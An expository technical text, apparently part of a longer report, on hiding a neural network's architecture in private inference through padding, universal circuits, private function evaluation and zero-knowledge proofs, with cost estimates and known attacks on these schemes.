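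A company can add extra attention heads in the same way as extra neurons, by putting zeros in the rows of the output matrix that receive their results. Widening the heads takes one more adjustment, because attention divides its scores by √k, where k is the length of a query or key. Going from k to a larger k′ therefore makes every score too small, and Gesmundo and Maile correct this by multiplying the key weights by √(k′/k). A company can avoid this adjustment by keeping heads at the common width of 128 and only adding more of them. A model with a hidden dimension of 5,120 and 40 heads would then get 64 heads at a hidden dimension of 8,192. If the original 40 query heads share eight sets of keys and values, the company can add three dummy query heads to each group of five.

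In a mixture-of-experts model, a dummy expert needs a router score so low that the router never selects it. In a secret-shared protocol, the server can lower that score by subtracting a large number from its own share, without sending a message. The overhead depends on how the protocol handles unselected experts. With *SecMoE*, padding from 32 to 128 experts would add about 24% to the running time. In the earlier *CryptoMoE* example, padding QWenMoE from 60 to 64 experts would raise the number of results from 540 to 576. To also hide how many experts run per token, the company can make extra selections and multiply their results by a secret zero.

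### Widening the hidden dimension

The hidden dimension is harder to pad because normalisation depends on it. RMSNorm divides each entry of the vector by the root of the mean square and multiplies it by a trained gain, g. *LENS* (2026) writes out the version used in practice, which includes a small constant ε to prevent division by zero:

yᵢ = gᵢxᵢ / √(m + ε), where m = (x₁² + … + x_d²) / d

Suppose d = 2 and the vector is (1, 7), and ignore ε and the gain. The mean square is (1 + 49) / 2 = 25, and dividing the vector by its square root, 5, gives (0.2, 1.4). If the company pads the vector with six zeros, the sum of squares stays at 50 but the mean falls to 50 / 8 = 6.25. Dividing by 2.5 then gives (0.4, 2.8) for the first two entries, twice as large as they should be.

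In general, padding from d to D multiplies m by d/D. Gesmundo and Maile compensate by multiplying the gain by √(d/D), which is ½ in this example. Their version of RMSNorm has no ε. With it, the repair is exact only if the company multiplies ε by d/D as well, an extra step derived here from the formula:

√(d/D) · gᵢxᵢ / √((d/D)m + (d/D)ε) = gᵢxᵢ / √(m + ε)

The company should keep the new ε secret. Designers commonly choose round values such as 0.00001, so a client that sees 0.00000625 could guess that the company multiplied by 0.625, which is 5,120 / 8,192, and so learn the true hidden dimension. In a secret-shared protocol, the server can add ε to its own share, so the client doesn't need to know it.

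The added entries must also stay zero from block to block. The company ensures this by putting zero columns in the table that converts tokens to vectors and in every matrix whose result is added to the hidden vector.

LayerNorm needs one more step, because it subtracts the vector's mean before dividing. The vector (1, 7) has a mean of 4, so LayerNorm first turns it into (−3, 3). Adding six zeros beforehand would lower the mean to 1, and subtracting 1 would give the wrong values and make the padding nonzero. Subtracting the mean before padding avoids both problems. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) points out that LayerNorm and RMSNorm are equivalent for a vector whose mean is zero. Padding (−3, 3) with zeros leaves the mean at zero, so the repair for RMSNorm applies.

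The company can do this subtraction once, in the weights. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for shrinking language models, and *GLF-Q* (2026), a method for quantising image models, both multiply the output matrices by

M = I − (1/d)11ᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is a d × d matrix of ones. Multiplying a vector by M subtracts its mean. If the company does the same to the token table, every vector that reaches a normalisation step already has a mean of zero. It can then run the model with RMSNorm, so the client can't tell which of the two the company trained with.

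*LEMON* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2023), which enlarges models before further training, pads a vector with the average of its entries instead of zero, so (1, 7) becomes (1, 7, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4). LayerNorm then subtracts 4 from every entry, which turns the padding into zeros. The gain needs the same factor of √(d/D).

Centring is harder in the original BERT because part of the vector reaches each normalisation from the previous one without passing through a matrix that could absorb M.

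### One procedure for every activation function

Padding a model's sizes doesn't hide which activation function it uses, such as ReLU or GELU. To hide that, every model has to compute its activation function by the same procedure, with different secret numbers.

A polynomial is one option. The parties always evaluate

c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + … + cₙxⁿ,

and only the server knows the coefficients. In an interactive protocol, they compute shares of the powers of x and then do one secure multiplication for each power. These n multiplications can share a round. *PolyDNN* warns that the degree of a polynomial may itself give the architecture away, so n has to be the same for every model, with zeros as the unused coefficients. All models then bear the cost of the most demanding function and the widest range of inputs.

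The other option is a secret table. In the earlier example, the firm's share is 96, the company's is 39, and the hidden value is 35 modulo 100. The company writes down the function's output for each of the 100 possible inputs, shifts the list by 39 places and adds a random mask to every entry. The firm picks entry 96 by oblivious transfer and gets the masked output for 35, but it can't tell whether the function was ReLU or GELU. With 8-bit values, the table has 256 entries and takes at least 256 bytes per value if the company sends it in the straightforward way. One BERT-base feed-forward layer on 128 tokens has 393,216 values, so it would need about 100 megabytes.

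A company can give a GELU model the same layout as SwiGLU by adding a second expanding matrix filled with zeros and setting its bias to 1, so that each GELU output is multiplied by 1. A block with a hidden dimension of d and a feed-forward width of 4d would then have 16d² weights instead of 12d², and its linear layers would need a third more computation.

### What padding costs

No paper appears to give a formula for the cost, but counting operations gives a good estimate. For each token, a linear layer does one multiplication per weight, and the number of weights in a block is proportional to d² if its other proportions stay the same. The number of values that go through activation functions and normalisation is proportional to d. Padding L blocks to L′ and d to D therefore multiplies

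- linear work by (L′/L)(D/d)²
- elementwise nonlinear work by (L′/L)(D/d)

For example, a company might pad a model with d = 5,120 and L = 48 to 8,192 and 64.

| | Real model | Padded model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden dimension | 5,120 | 8,192 | 1.6 |
| Blocks | 48 | 64 | 1.33 |
| Weights in the blocks, at 12d² per block | 15.1 billion | 51.5 billion | 3.4 |
| Activation-function inputs per token, at 4d per block | 983,040 | 2,097,152 | 2.1 |

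The company would have to run a 52-billion-weight model to get the answers of a 15-billion-weight one. Comparing queries with keys also grows by a factor of 2.1 if the heads keep their width, so the total would grow by a factor closer to 2.1 for very long texts and closer to 3.4 where matrix multiplication dominates.

Disguising BERT-base as BERT-large, which has 24 blocks and a hidden dimension of 1,024, would multiply linear work by 3.6 and nonlinear work by 2.7. On a fast network, the hybrid protocol of Zhu and colleagues would then take roughly 5.6 to 7.5 minutes instead of 2.1. The extra depth would also double the number of communication rounds from 84 to 168, which would matter more on a slow connection. The extra width would add no rounds.

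Some padding doesn't increase the number of ciphertexts the parties send. In the earlier example, the company could pad the hidden dimension from 705 to 768 without sending more ciphertexts.

The formulas don't include the speed lost when one procedure has to serve many networks. Designers speed up private inference by fitting the data layout and the polynomials to a particular network, and a shared procedure can't fit each network as well. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) makes this point about cryptographic proofs of inference, where hiding the architecture usually makes the proof more complex and leaves fewer chances to optimise it.

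### Choosing the size classes

Padding every model to the size of the largest would hide the most, but even a small model would then need as much computation and communication as the largest. A company could instead define a set of standard sizes and round each model up to the next one. Architectures padded to the same public size form a size class, and the client can't tell them apart from the protocol's messages.

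If each standard size is r times the one before, rounding up multiplies the hidden dimension and the depth by at most r each. Linear work then grows by at most r × r² = r³, and elementwise nonlinear work by at most r². The table applies this to hidden dimensions from 1,024 to 16,384 and depths from 16 to 128. The averages assume models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The last column counts only hidden dimensions that are multiples of 128.

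| Spacing r | Linear work, worst case | Linear work, average | Nonlinear work, worst case | Number of classes | Designs per class, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8× | 3.1× | 4× | 12 | 1,120 |
| 1.41 | 2.8× | 1.7× | 2× | 48 | 280 |
| 1.25 | 2.0× | 1.4× | 1.6× | 130 | 103 |
| 1.1 | 1.3× | 1.2× | 1.2× | 660 | 20 |

Spacing the standard sizes a factor of 1.41 apart looks like a reasonable compromise. It adds 70% to the linear work on average and leaves the client with a few hundred possible designs. This protects the model less than a few hundred equally likely designs would, because developers favour certain sizes and a client would guess those first.

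The client still learns the class. If it knows that the company rounds up to powers of two, it can infer from the padded values of 8,192 and 64 that the hidden dimension is between 4,096 and 8,192 and the depth is between 32 and 64. The blocks must then have between 6.4 and 51.5 billion weights. The client can estimate the total more closely with Li's questions about obscure facts, so padding hides the model's shape better than its size. Padding also hides little from a client that knows the company offers only two models, if they fall into different classes.

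A more serious limitation is that padding hides the number and size of a model's layers but not their kind, and a new kind of layer may be the most valuable secret in an architecture. Padding can hide a new layer only if the company can express it as a standard block with particular weights. If the company adds the layer to the standard block instead, every client will see it. Hiding it completely would require a more general method, such as a universal circuit, which can simulate any circuit up to a given size.

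### How a client could recognise the dummy parts

In principle, padding needs no new security proof, as long as the server treats the dummy weights exactly like the real ones. A padded model is an ordinary model with 64 blocks and a hidden dimension of 8,192. If a protocol is proven to hide the weights but not the architecture, the client may learn those two numbers. The true sizes are reflected only in the weights, which the protocol already hides.

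The server could save time by skipping the multiplications for matrices that contain only zeros. It would still have to send messages of the right length, but it would send them sooner. A client that timed the replies could then count 16 fast blocks among the 64 and conclude that the real depth is 48. Pruning software that automatically removes zero weights would cause the same problem.

A server that does all the computation can still reveal the dummies through the ciphertexts it sends. In the toy encryption scheme with the key 1001, the server might multiply the ciphertext 5028 by a weight of 3, add a mask of 61 and send 15,145. If the weight is zero, the client receives only the mask, 61, which is obviously not a normal ciphertext. Multiplying by zero has a similar effect in real schemes. The server can prevent this by adding a fresh encryption of zero, such as 4034, which turns the 61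 into 4095. Juvekar and colleagues require their encryption scheme to have function privacy, which rules out such leaks.

Dummy parts can have nonzero weights. In *LEMON*, Wang and colleagues also build dummy blocks from pairs of identical neurons with opposite outgoing weights. If both neurons output 6 and their weights are 0.5 and −0.5, together they contribute 3 − 3 = 0. The server then has no zero matrix to skip, although rounding errors may keep the two contributions from cancelling exactly.

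Anything the protocol makes public can also reveal the padding. For example, a long run of zeros in the LayerNorm scales and shifts that Zhu and colleagues publish would mark the dummy entries. *GLF-Q* folds the scales and shifts into the next matrix, so there would be none to publish.

A client that converts its own tokens to vectors would see 3,072 columns of zeros in the conversion table. The company could try to disguise them by rotating the hidden vector. *SliceGPT* relies on the fact that an RMSNorm model computes the same function after a rotation if the neighbouring matrices compensate for it. A rotation could turn (5, 0), where the 0 is padding, into (3, 4), which has the same length. But the rank of the table would still be at most 5,120, and the client could calculate it. The client could do the same with the output scores if the protocol returns all of them. The server therefore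 has to do the conversion itself and return only the chosen token.

In a secret-shared protocol, a dishonest client could also test neurons one at a time by adding a large number to its share of a neuron's output and checking whether the answer changes. A dummy neuron's outgoing weights are zero, so changing its output has no effect. If the client tested 100 random neurons in a real block and 37 had no effect, it could estimate that the true feed-forward width is about 63% of the padded one. Repeating the test across all 64 blocks would expose the dummy blocks. Most private inference systems rule this attack out by assuming semi-honest parties. Orlandi and colleagues were concerned in 2007 about users who feed false data into the middle of a protocol. A company that relies on padding would need a protocol that detects such tampering, and protocols that do are usually slower.

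Dummy parts offer much less protection when the company gives the model to users. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning as a Service* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes KeyObf, a system for models that run on users' devices. KeyObf inserts dummy nodes and connections whose outputs the real layers never use. It also replaces the layer sizes recorded in the model file with either random numbers or the largest size in the network. The accompanying software ignores these numbers, so the false sizes require no extra computation.

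The customer has both the file and the software, so it can watch the model run and, in principle, trace which outputs the real layers use, discard the rest and measure the true sizes. Song and colleagues report that common file-conversion tools failed on the disguised models, but a tool that observes the running program still extracted 48.9% of the weights. They don't report testing whether an attacker could identify the dummy nodes. With the scheme's other protections included, average running time across six image classifiers rose from 209 to 391 milliseconds. This is a smaller increase than in the padding example above, but the scheme only makes reverse engineering harder and has no proof that the architecture stays hidden.

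## Making the whole function secret

Padding hides the size of a model's layers, but the client still sees what kind of layers they are. To hide that too, a company needs private function evaluation, a form of secure computation in which the function itself is one party's secret input. *Making Private Function Evaluation Safer, Faster, and Simpler* (Liu, Wang and Yiu) defines it as hiding everything about the function except its input length, its output length and an upper limit on its size.

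The law firm would then learn only that the company's model reads up to 128 tokens, returns one token, and needs no more than, say, 10^12 logic gates. A transformer, an LSTM and an unpublished design would all look the same. Size classes make models look the same only if they are built from the same kinds of layers.

### A universal circuit in miniature

The standard method uses a universal circuit, U, which takes a description p of another circuit and an input x, and computes that circuit's output on x. If p describes a circuit for f, then U(p, x) = f(x). Both parties know U, so they can run it as an ordinary garbled circuit. The client supplies x and the server supplies p.

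A universal circuit consists mainly of universal gates and switches. A universal gate takes two bits and outputs one of four secret bits, one for each of the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. The secret bits 0001 make it an AND gate, 0111 an OR gate and 0110 an XOR gate. A switch takes two values and either passes them through or swaps them, depending on one secret bit.

Suppose the client's input is three bits, a, b and c. A switch can swap b and c. Gate 1 reads a and the switch's upper output, and gate 2 reads gate 1's result and the switch's lower output. The server can program this circuit with nine bits.

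| Secret function | Swap b and c | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a AND b) XOR c | 0 | 0001 | 0110 |
| (a OR c) AND b | 1 | 0111 | 0001 |

For a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, the first program returns 1 and the second returns 0. The client handles one switch and two gates in both cases, so it can't tell which function it helped compute.

To apply the switch with secret bit s, the parties compute t = s AND (b XOR c), then output b XOR t and c XOR t. This takes only one AND gate and three XOR gates, and XOR gates need no ciphertexts in a garbled circuit. In this small example, gate 2 always reads gate 1, but a real universal circuit must let every gate read any input or any earlier gate's result, so it consists mostly of switches.

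### How fast universal circuits grow

To describe a circuit's wiring, the server has to name the source of every gate's inputs. With n inputs and gates in total, each name takes about log₂ n bits, so the description grows in proportion to n log n, and the universal circuit has to be at least that large. Leslie Valiant published two constructions with this growth rate in 1976, and the better one uses about 4.75 n log₂ n AND gates. Later work has only reduced the constant. *Pushing the Limits of Valiant's Universal Circuits* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) lowered it to 3, the best so far.

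| Construction | AND gates | Per original gate, n = 10^8 | Per original gate, n = 10^12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant, 1976 | 4.75 n log₂ n | 126 | 189 |
| Improved version of Valiant's, 2019 | 4.5 n log₂ n | 120 | 179 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2021 | 3 n log₂ n | 80 | 120 |

In *Improving the Efficiency of Private Function Evaluation via Optimized Universal Circuits*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) still give 3 as the best known constant and prove a lower bound of 2, so better constructions could save at most another third.

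The true overhead is higher than the table shows. The n gates of the original circuit include XOR gates, which add almost no overhead when their positions are public. A universal circuit hides those positions, so it has to treat XOR gates like all the others.

When the language model BERT-base processes 128 tokens, about a paragraph of text, its 85 million block weights are used in about 10.9 billion multiplications. At 100 gates per multiplication, a low estimate even for 8-bit numbers, that makes about 10^12 gates. *FLUENT* (Günther, Schmidt and colleagues) puts the traffic for a garbled AND gate at 1.5 times the key length, or 24 bytes with 128-bit keys. The ordinary garbled circuit would therefore require at most 24 terabytes of traffic. The universal circuit would require about 2.9 petabytes, which would occupy a 10-gigabit connection for almost four weeks.

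Secret sharing would send less data per gate, but it needs a round of messages for each layer of AND gates. The number of these layers in a universal circuit can grow in proportion to n, so the parties might have to exchange billions of messages one after another.

### A neural network with secret wiring

Universal circuits are much more efficient when their building blocks are larger, because there are fewer connections to hide. *Breaking the Size Barrier* (Disser, Günther and colleagues) replaces two-input gates with lookup tables that have several inputs and outputs, which makes the circuits 1.13 to 2.18 times smaller for common functions. *Generalized Universal Circuits for Secure Evaluation of Private Functions* (Sadeghi and Schneider, 2009) had already gone much further by using whole neurons as building blocks.

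Neurons are easier to wire than ordinary gates. A neuron sums its weighted inputs, so their order doesn't matter as long as the server puts the weights in the same order. The switches therefore only have to deliver the right set of inputs to each neuron. If two connections come from the same source, the server can merge them by adding their weights.

Sadeghi and Schneider applied this to the sonar network from the early padding experiments, which has 60 inputs, 12 hidden neurons and 2 outputs. They allowed each neuron 15 inputs and 20-bit weights, which requires at most 1,330 gates per neuron.

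| What the server hides, besides the weights | Gates in neurons | Gates for routing | Traffic | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real neurons among 75 in a fixed grid | 99,750 | 0 | 4.2 MB | 11.3 s |
| All connections between 12 neurons | 15,960 | 2,304 | 0.79 MB | 4.0 s |
| All connections, and the number of neurons up to 75 | 99,750 | 27,371 | 5.4 MB | 13.4 s |

Routing increases the gate count by 14% for 12 neurons and by 27% for 75 neurons. Breaking the 12 neurons into two-input gates and using Valiant's construction would have required 4.2 million gates for routing instead of 2,304.

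The padding protocol of Orlandi and colleagues needed only 76 kilobytes for the same network, and 11.7 seconds on different laptops. But Sadeghi and Schneider object that the earlier homomorphic protocols could not completely hide the structure and had no security proof. The universal circuit takes one round instead of one per layer, and its security follows from that of the garbled circuit.

The client still learns the number of inputs and outputs, the maximum number of neurons, the maximum number of inputs per neuron and the precision of the weights. The limit of 15 inputs is also fairly low. A neuron that reads all 60 sonar values would need about 5,500 gates by the paper's formula, four times as many as a neuron with 15 inputs. These neurons also output a single bit, while neurons in a transformer output numbers with many bits and can have thousands of inputs.

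Secret wiring would also add little privacy to a transformer, because nearly every linear layer connects all its inputs to all its outputs. The server can already hide a missing connection by giving it a weight of zero, but this doesn't hide whether the next step is a softmax, a GELU or something new.

### Hiding the wiring without a universal circuit

*How to Hide Circuits in MPC*, by Mohassel and Sadeghian, splits the problem into hiding which wire leads where and hiding what each gate does. It describes the wiring as a list of the source of each gate input. In the miniature example, the sources are a, b, c and gate 1, numbered 1 to 4, so (a AND b) XOR c has the list 1, 2, 4, 3, and (a OR c) AND b has the list 1, 3, 4, 2.

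The parties process one gate at a time. They hold secret shares of its two input values and run a small protocol in which only the server knows the gate's type. They then feed their shares of the result into a second protocol, which copies it to the destinations on the server's list. Fresh random masks stop the client from recognising the value when it appears again.

The copying can use either switches or homomorphic encryption. With switches, the work still grows as n log n, but most of it is fast symmetric encryption. Mohassel and Sadeghian estimate that their two-party version is about twice as efficient as Valiant's circuits on standard examples.

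With homomorphic encryption, the complexity grows only in proportion to n. In the garbled-circuit version, the client creates the keys for each source and sends them encrypted to the server. The server copies the ciphertexts into the order of its list, masks them and sends them back. The client decrypts two masked keys for every gate but can't tell which sources they came from. It then garbles every gate as a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1. Any function can be built from NAND gates, so the wiring alone determines the function and there are no gate types to hide.

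Jonathan Katz and Lior Malka designed the first protocol of this kind in 2011, and many cryptographers expected it to be slower than universal circuits in practice. Holz, Kiss and colleagues optimised and implemented it in *Linear-Complexity Private Function Evaluation is Practical* (2020). According to Liu, Wang and Yiu, for circuits with a million gates, this implementation was 3.3 times as fast as the best universal-circuit system on a local network and 7 times as fast on a long-distance one. Those universal circuits had a constant of 4.5, and with today's constant of 3, the lead would probably shrink to about 2.2 and 4.7 times.

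Liu, Wang and Yiu add a way to prepare the secret function once and reuse that preparation with any number of clients, which would suit a company with one model. They also offer a version in which a party that cheats is caught with probability one half, and the other party gets a certificate that proves it. This version takes about 2.6 times as much computation as a protocol that assumes honest behaviour.

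Neural networks consist mainly of additions and multiplications, so an arithmetic circuit is more natural to hide than one made of logic gates. Universal circuits are impractical for this because known arithmetic ones can grow with the fifth power of the original circuit's size. Mohassel and Sadeghian's method handles arithmetic circuits between two parties with complexity proportional to n. *Private Function Evaluation with Linear Complexity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this to many parties, with complexity proportional to both n and the number of parties. *Information-Theoretic SFE and PFE with Reduced Communication* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids universal circuits in protocols whose security doesn't depend on a hard mathematical problem, and reduces the growth from the fifth power to the square. These protocols require an honest majority, so a client and a server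 could not run them on their own.

Even if a protocol's work grows only linearly with the size of the function, a transformer requires a lot of it. BERT-base performs 10.9 billion multiplications and a similar number of additions. Together these operations have more than 40 billion inputs, and a general protocol has to hide the source of each one separately. A hybrid protocol can handle a whole matrix multiplication as one step, with thousands of values in each ciphertext, only because both parties know that the step is a matrix multiplication.

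### Keeping only part of the function secret

*Practical Secure Evaluation of Semi-Private Functions* (Paus, Sadeghi and Schneider, 2009) proposed a compromise in which the client knows a class of functions but not which member of it the server has chosen. Addition and subtraction, for example, can use circuits with the same wiring, so hiding which one the server is using adds little computation. By this definition, ordinary private inference is already semi-private, since the architecture defines the class and the weights select the member.

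Günther and colleagues built a tool that lets a programmer mark each part of a program as public or private. Basic operations, including floating-point arithmetic, required 51 to 68 times as many resources when hidden, and SHA-256, a standard hash function, required 129 times as many. These measurements are in line with the theoretical overheads. In a program that calculates car insurance premiums, hiding only the sensitive parts was 7.7 times as fast as hiding everything.

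*TETRIS* (Izabachène and Bossuat, 2024) keeps the general form of a computation public and its details secret. A scientist wants to know whether a hospital's database contains at least a certain number of patients who meet enough of the scientist's criteria. The hospital knows it must score each patient, add up the scores and compare them with a threshold, but the scoring rules and thresholds stay encrypted. The system searches hundreds of thousands of records in a few minutes.

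Gate-hiding garbled circuits hide only what each gate does. They reveal the wiring, which can give away more than the designer intended. With 16 possible types per gate, a circuit with 100 gates has 16^100 possible assignments, too many to try one by one. *Function Recovery Attacks in Gate-Hiding Garbled Circuits using SAT Solving* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the wiring makes the search much easier.

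Many assignments are equivalent. If one gate's output is inverted and the next gate compensates, the circuit computes the same function, so the attacker needs to consider only one of the two versions. This and similar rules cut the options for many gates from 16 to 8, 6 or 3. The attack then chooses inputs, observes the outputs and finds an assignment that fits them using a SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical constraints. The attack recovered a function that outputs 1 for exactly one of 65,536 possible inputs after 85 queries.

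Yin and colleagues' attack succeeded within 24 hours on circuits with hundreds of gates, which are tiny compared with a neural network. The attack finds a circuit that computes the right function, but it may not be the one the server used. The attack is therefore less of a threat to a company that wants to hide how its design works than to one that wants to prevent copying.

### Choosing each layer's type in secret

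A transformer has a much simpler layout than an arbitrary circuit, because its attention and feed-forward layers all take in and output vectors of the same length. A company could use this to build a semi-private system for neural networks, with a fixed row of slots. The server would secretly choose each slot's layer type from a public menu.

The simplest way to hide which type a slot uses is to run every available type in every slot and multiply the unwanted results by a secret zero, as already described for experts. Each slot then requires as much work as all the types combined.

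BERT-base would need 24 slots. Attention has 4d² weights and the feed-forward network has 8d², so the average is 6d² per slot. The table compares this average with the number of weights the parties would have to process to cover a longer menu.

| Types on the menu | Weights per slot | Linear work compared with BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, feed-forward | 12d² | 2× |
| The same, plus a convolution over three neighbouring tokens | 15d² | 2.5× |
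| The same, plus an LSTM | 23d² | 3.8× |

The LSTM would slow the protocol more than the table suggests. It reads tokens one after another, and every slot takes as long as the slowest type on the menu, so with 128 tokens each slot would need at least 128 rounds, even if the company never chose the LSTM. The total would be at least 3,072 rounds, compared with 84 for BERT-base in the protocol of Zhu and colleagues.

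Some layer types can share their matrices. Attention starts by multiplying by three d × d matrices, and the feed-forward network starts with one d × 4d matrix. The server could use a single d × 4d matrix for either type, leaving a quarter of it empty when the layer is attention. The parties would then run both softmax attention and GELU on the result, and multiply all 5d output values by a final 5d × d matrix. The server would select the layer type by setting the rows for the unwanted values to zero, which requires no extra step.

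Each slot would then have 9d² weights, so two slots would have 18d² instead of the 12d² in a real block. Linear work would rise by half and nonlinear work would double. The parties can run softmax's three rounds alongside GELU's four, so the 24 slots would take 96 rounds instead of 84. A slot whose final matrix is all zeros would do nothing, so adding such slots would also hide the depth.

These are estimates from counting operations. No published system for private transformer inference appears to hide the choice of layer type. The closest is the image-classification protocol of Juvekar and colleagues, which hides whether a layer is convolutional or fully connected. That works because both are matrix multiplications with different patterns of weights. *SecMoE* selects an expert in secret and runs only that one, but its experts all perform the same operations. Attention and a feed-forward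 network perform different operations, so the parties can't merge them by mixing their weights.

Rizomiliotis and colleagues said that hiding the architecture from the server is prohibitively resource-intensive. When the server instead owns the model, hiding the order of a few known layer types might take only about twice the resources needed when the order is revealed.

Such a system could protect some design choices. In the Gemma model described earlier, only 5 of the 30 blocks apply attention to the whole text. If the parties ran full attention in every block, the server could secretly mask distant tokens in the other 25. The client would then have 142,506 possible arrangements of the five full-attention blocks to consider, though regular spacing would be an obvious first guess. The company would lose the computational savings from limiting attention to nearby tokens.

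But the menu would be public, so a company that listed a new kind of layer would reveal it to every client. Hiding it among dozens of decoys would not help much, since a competitor could study them all.

A non-interactive protocol based on fully homomorphic encryption needs no menu, because the client computes none of the layers. Liu, Wang and Yiu considered private function evaluation trivial to build this way but too slow. BERT-base now runs under encryption in seconds, so for neural networks the approach is no longer too slow, at least compared with universal circuits. A company that wants to hide a new kind of layer would do better to use a non-interactive protocol, with the precautions described earlier, than to make an interactive one hide the whole function.

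## Proving which model was run without showing its structure

A company that hides its model's architecture could charge for a large model and run a smaller one, because its clients would no longer see the messages shrink when it switched models.

Encryption doesn't stop a server from running a worse model than it promised. Riasi, Guajardo and Hoang (2024) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Verifiable Neural Network Inference Service* that a server can apply low-quality weights to encrypted data as easily as good ones. Most private inference protocols, including *FESC* (2026), a design for long texts, rule out such cheating by assuming that the parties are semi-honest, meaning that they follow the protocol.

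Even when a model's architecture is visible, it reveals only some substitutions. An older version of the same model, with different weights in the same layers, would produce identical traffic. *NanoZK* (2026), a system for checking language models, also considers providers that prune or quantise a model without telling customers, or make up the output.

### Committing to a model

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To use one for inference, the company first publishes a commitment to its model, which is a short string that hides the model but prevents the company from later claiming that it committed to a different one. With each answer, the company sends a proof that the committed model produces that output from the given input.

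Daza, Montes and Ràfols give the example of a secret credit-scoring formula in *Improving the Efficiency of Function-Hiding Functional Commitments*. Alice and Bob each send in their financial data and want to know that the lender used the same formula for both. The lender can show this with a commitment and two proofs.

The commitment doesn't show that the formula or the model is any good. A company could commit to the cheap substitute on the first day. To rule this out, the company could answer a public set of test questions and prove each answer under the same commitment, so that customers know how well the committed model performs. A proof that the model has a certain number of weights would be less useful, since the company could pad a small model with dummy weights.

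### How a network becomes a list of constraints

To prove a computation, software first breaks it into additions and multiplications. It then usually writes these as a rank-1 constraint system (R1CS), a list of equations in which one sum times another equals a third. *zkVC* (2025) gives the example y = (x₁ + w)(x₂ + w), which fits in a single constraint.

A neuron with two inputs takes a few more. Suppose the inputs are 2 and 4, the weights are 3 and 5, and the activation function squares the weighted sum.

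| Constraint | With numbers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ × x₁ = p₁ | 3 × 2 = 6 | weight the first input |
| w₂ × x₂ = p₂ | 5 × 4 = 20 | weight the second input |
| (p₁ + p₂) × (p₁ + p₂) = y | 26 × 26 = 676 | add and apply the activation function |

The software puts all the values into one list, z = (x₁, x₂, w₁, w₂, p₁, p₂, y), and the equations into three matrices, A, B and C. Each row of a matrix picks out the values that go into one sum. The third row of A, for example, is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0), because the third constraint starts with p₁ + p₂. The whole computation is correct if

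Az ∘ Bz = Cz,

where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry.

The proof hides the weights, which are in z, but the architecture is in the matrices A, B and C. Anyone who reads them can work out the layers, their sizes and the connections between them. For example, a neuron with a third input would add a row to each matrix. In a convolutional layer, the same weight appears in one constraint for every position of the filter, so if w₁ multiplies pixels 1, 3, 5 and 7, the stride is 2.

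Standard proof systems treat these matrices as public. Daza and colleagues show this with the kind of simulator used in security proofs for private inference. In ordinary zero knowledge, the simulator receives the constraint system and the public input, so the proof may reveal anything about the constraints. A proof that hides the function requires a simulator that works from the public input alone.

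Some checks work only if the client knows the architecture. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the client picks a random path from an output neuron back to the input and checks each neuron on the way against the neurons that feed it, so it has to know which neurons those are. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, many systems for proving inference reveal the architecture even when they hide the weights.

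### Committing to the wiring as well

*Efficient Functional Commitments* (Boneh, Nguyen and Ozdemir, 2021) showed how to commit to a secret function and prove its outputs. Many proof systems already compress the matrices A, B and C into a short verification key, so the client never has to read them. Using this key as the commitment causes several problems.

Normally a trusted party, or the client itself, computes the key. When the function is secret, only the company can compute the key, so it has to prove that it did so correctly. The proofs also need extra randomness so that they don't leak facts about the matrices.

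A set of constraints may also allow more than one answer. For x = 9, the constraint y × y = x has two solutions, 3 and −3, and a dishonest company could choose whichever suits it. A client who can read the constraints would notice the ambiguity, but one who sees only a commitment can't. Boneh and colleagues therefore add a proof of function relation, which shows that the hidden constraints give exactly one output for each input. One way to guarantee this is to require each constraint to compute one new value from values earlier in the list. The neuron above meets this condition if the inputs and committed weights come first, but y × y = x doesn't, because y appears on both sides of the multiplication sign.

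According to Daza and colleagues, proofs in the 2021 scheme are about 21 kilobytes, and their own version reduces this to about 1.6 kilobytes. The client learns only an upper limit on the circuit's size, much as with a universal circuit. But these are general methods, and a large neural network has far too many multiplications to list a constraint for each one.

### Hiding the layers of an image classifier

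*Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adapts this approach to convolutional networks. Earlier schemes for these networks revealed the number and order of the layers, the filter sizes, the strides and the residual connections, which carry a value past one or more layers. Guo and colleagues generalise R1CS to pR1CS, which makes the architecture easier to commit to. Proofs of a matrix multiplication are at least three times as fast with pR1CS as with ordinary R1CS. The company also proves that the committed architecture is a valid function.

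For a batch of 64 inputs on VGG16, the prover took 30% longer than the prover in a 2023 scheme that reveals the architecture, which the paper describes as the best earlier scheme. It was 2.3 times as fast as zkCNN, a well-known 2021 system. The overhead for a single image may well be higher, since inputs in a batch can share the work that concerns only the architecture.

The comparison also depends on the baseline. Qu, Guo and colleagues (2025), an overlapping group, report proving VGG16 in 12.6 seconds, 6.7 times as fast as zkCNN, in *VerfCNN, Optimal Complexity zkSNARK for Convolutional Neural Networks*, which appeared a few weeks earlier. Dividing 6.7 by 2.3 suggests a proof that hides the architecture now takes about 2.9 times as long as the fastest one that reveals it, although the two papers may have used different test conditions. Combining VerfCNN's method with a hidden architecture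 might be possible and would narrow the gap.

The client knows the input and output, so it knows the size of the image and the number of categories. It also knows that the model is a convolutional network, and presumably a limit on the size of the constraint system. This is little to reveal for a company that wants to hide filter sizes and strides. The protocol would be less useful to a company with a new kind of layer that doesn't fit this convolutional form.

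### Proofs over whole matrices

*Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) presents Evalyn, a system that uses matrix operations as building blocks instead of individual multiplications. A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. Evalyn represents a network as a graph whose nodes are operations such as multiplying two matrices or applying an activation function.

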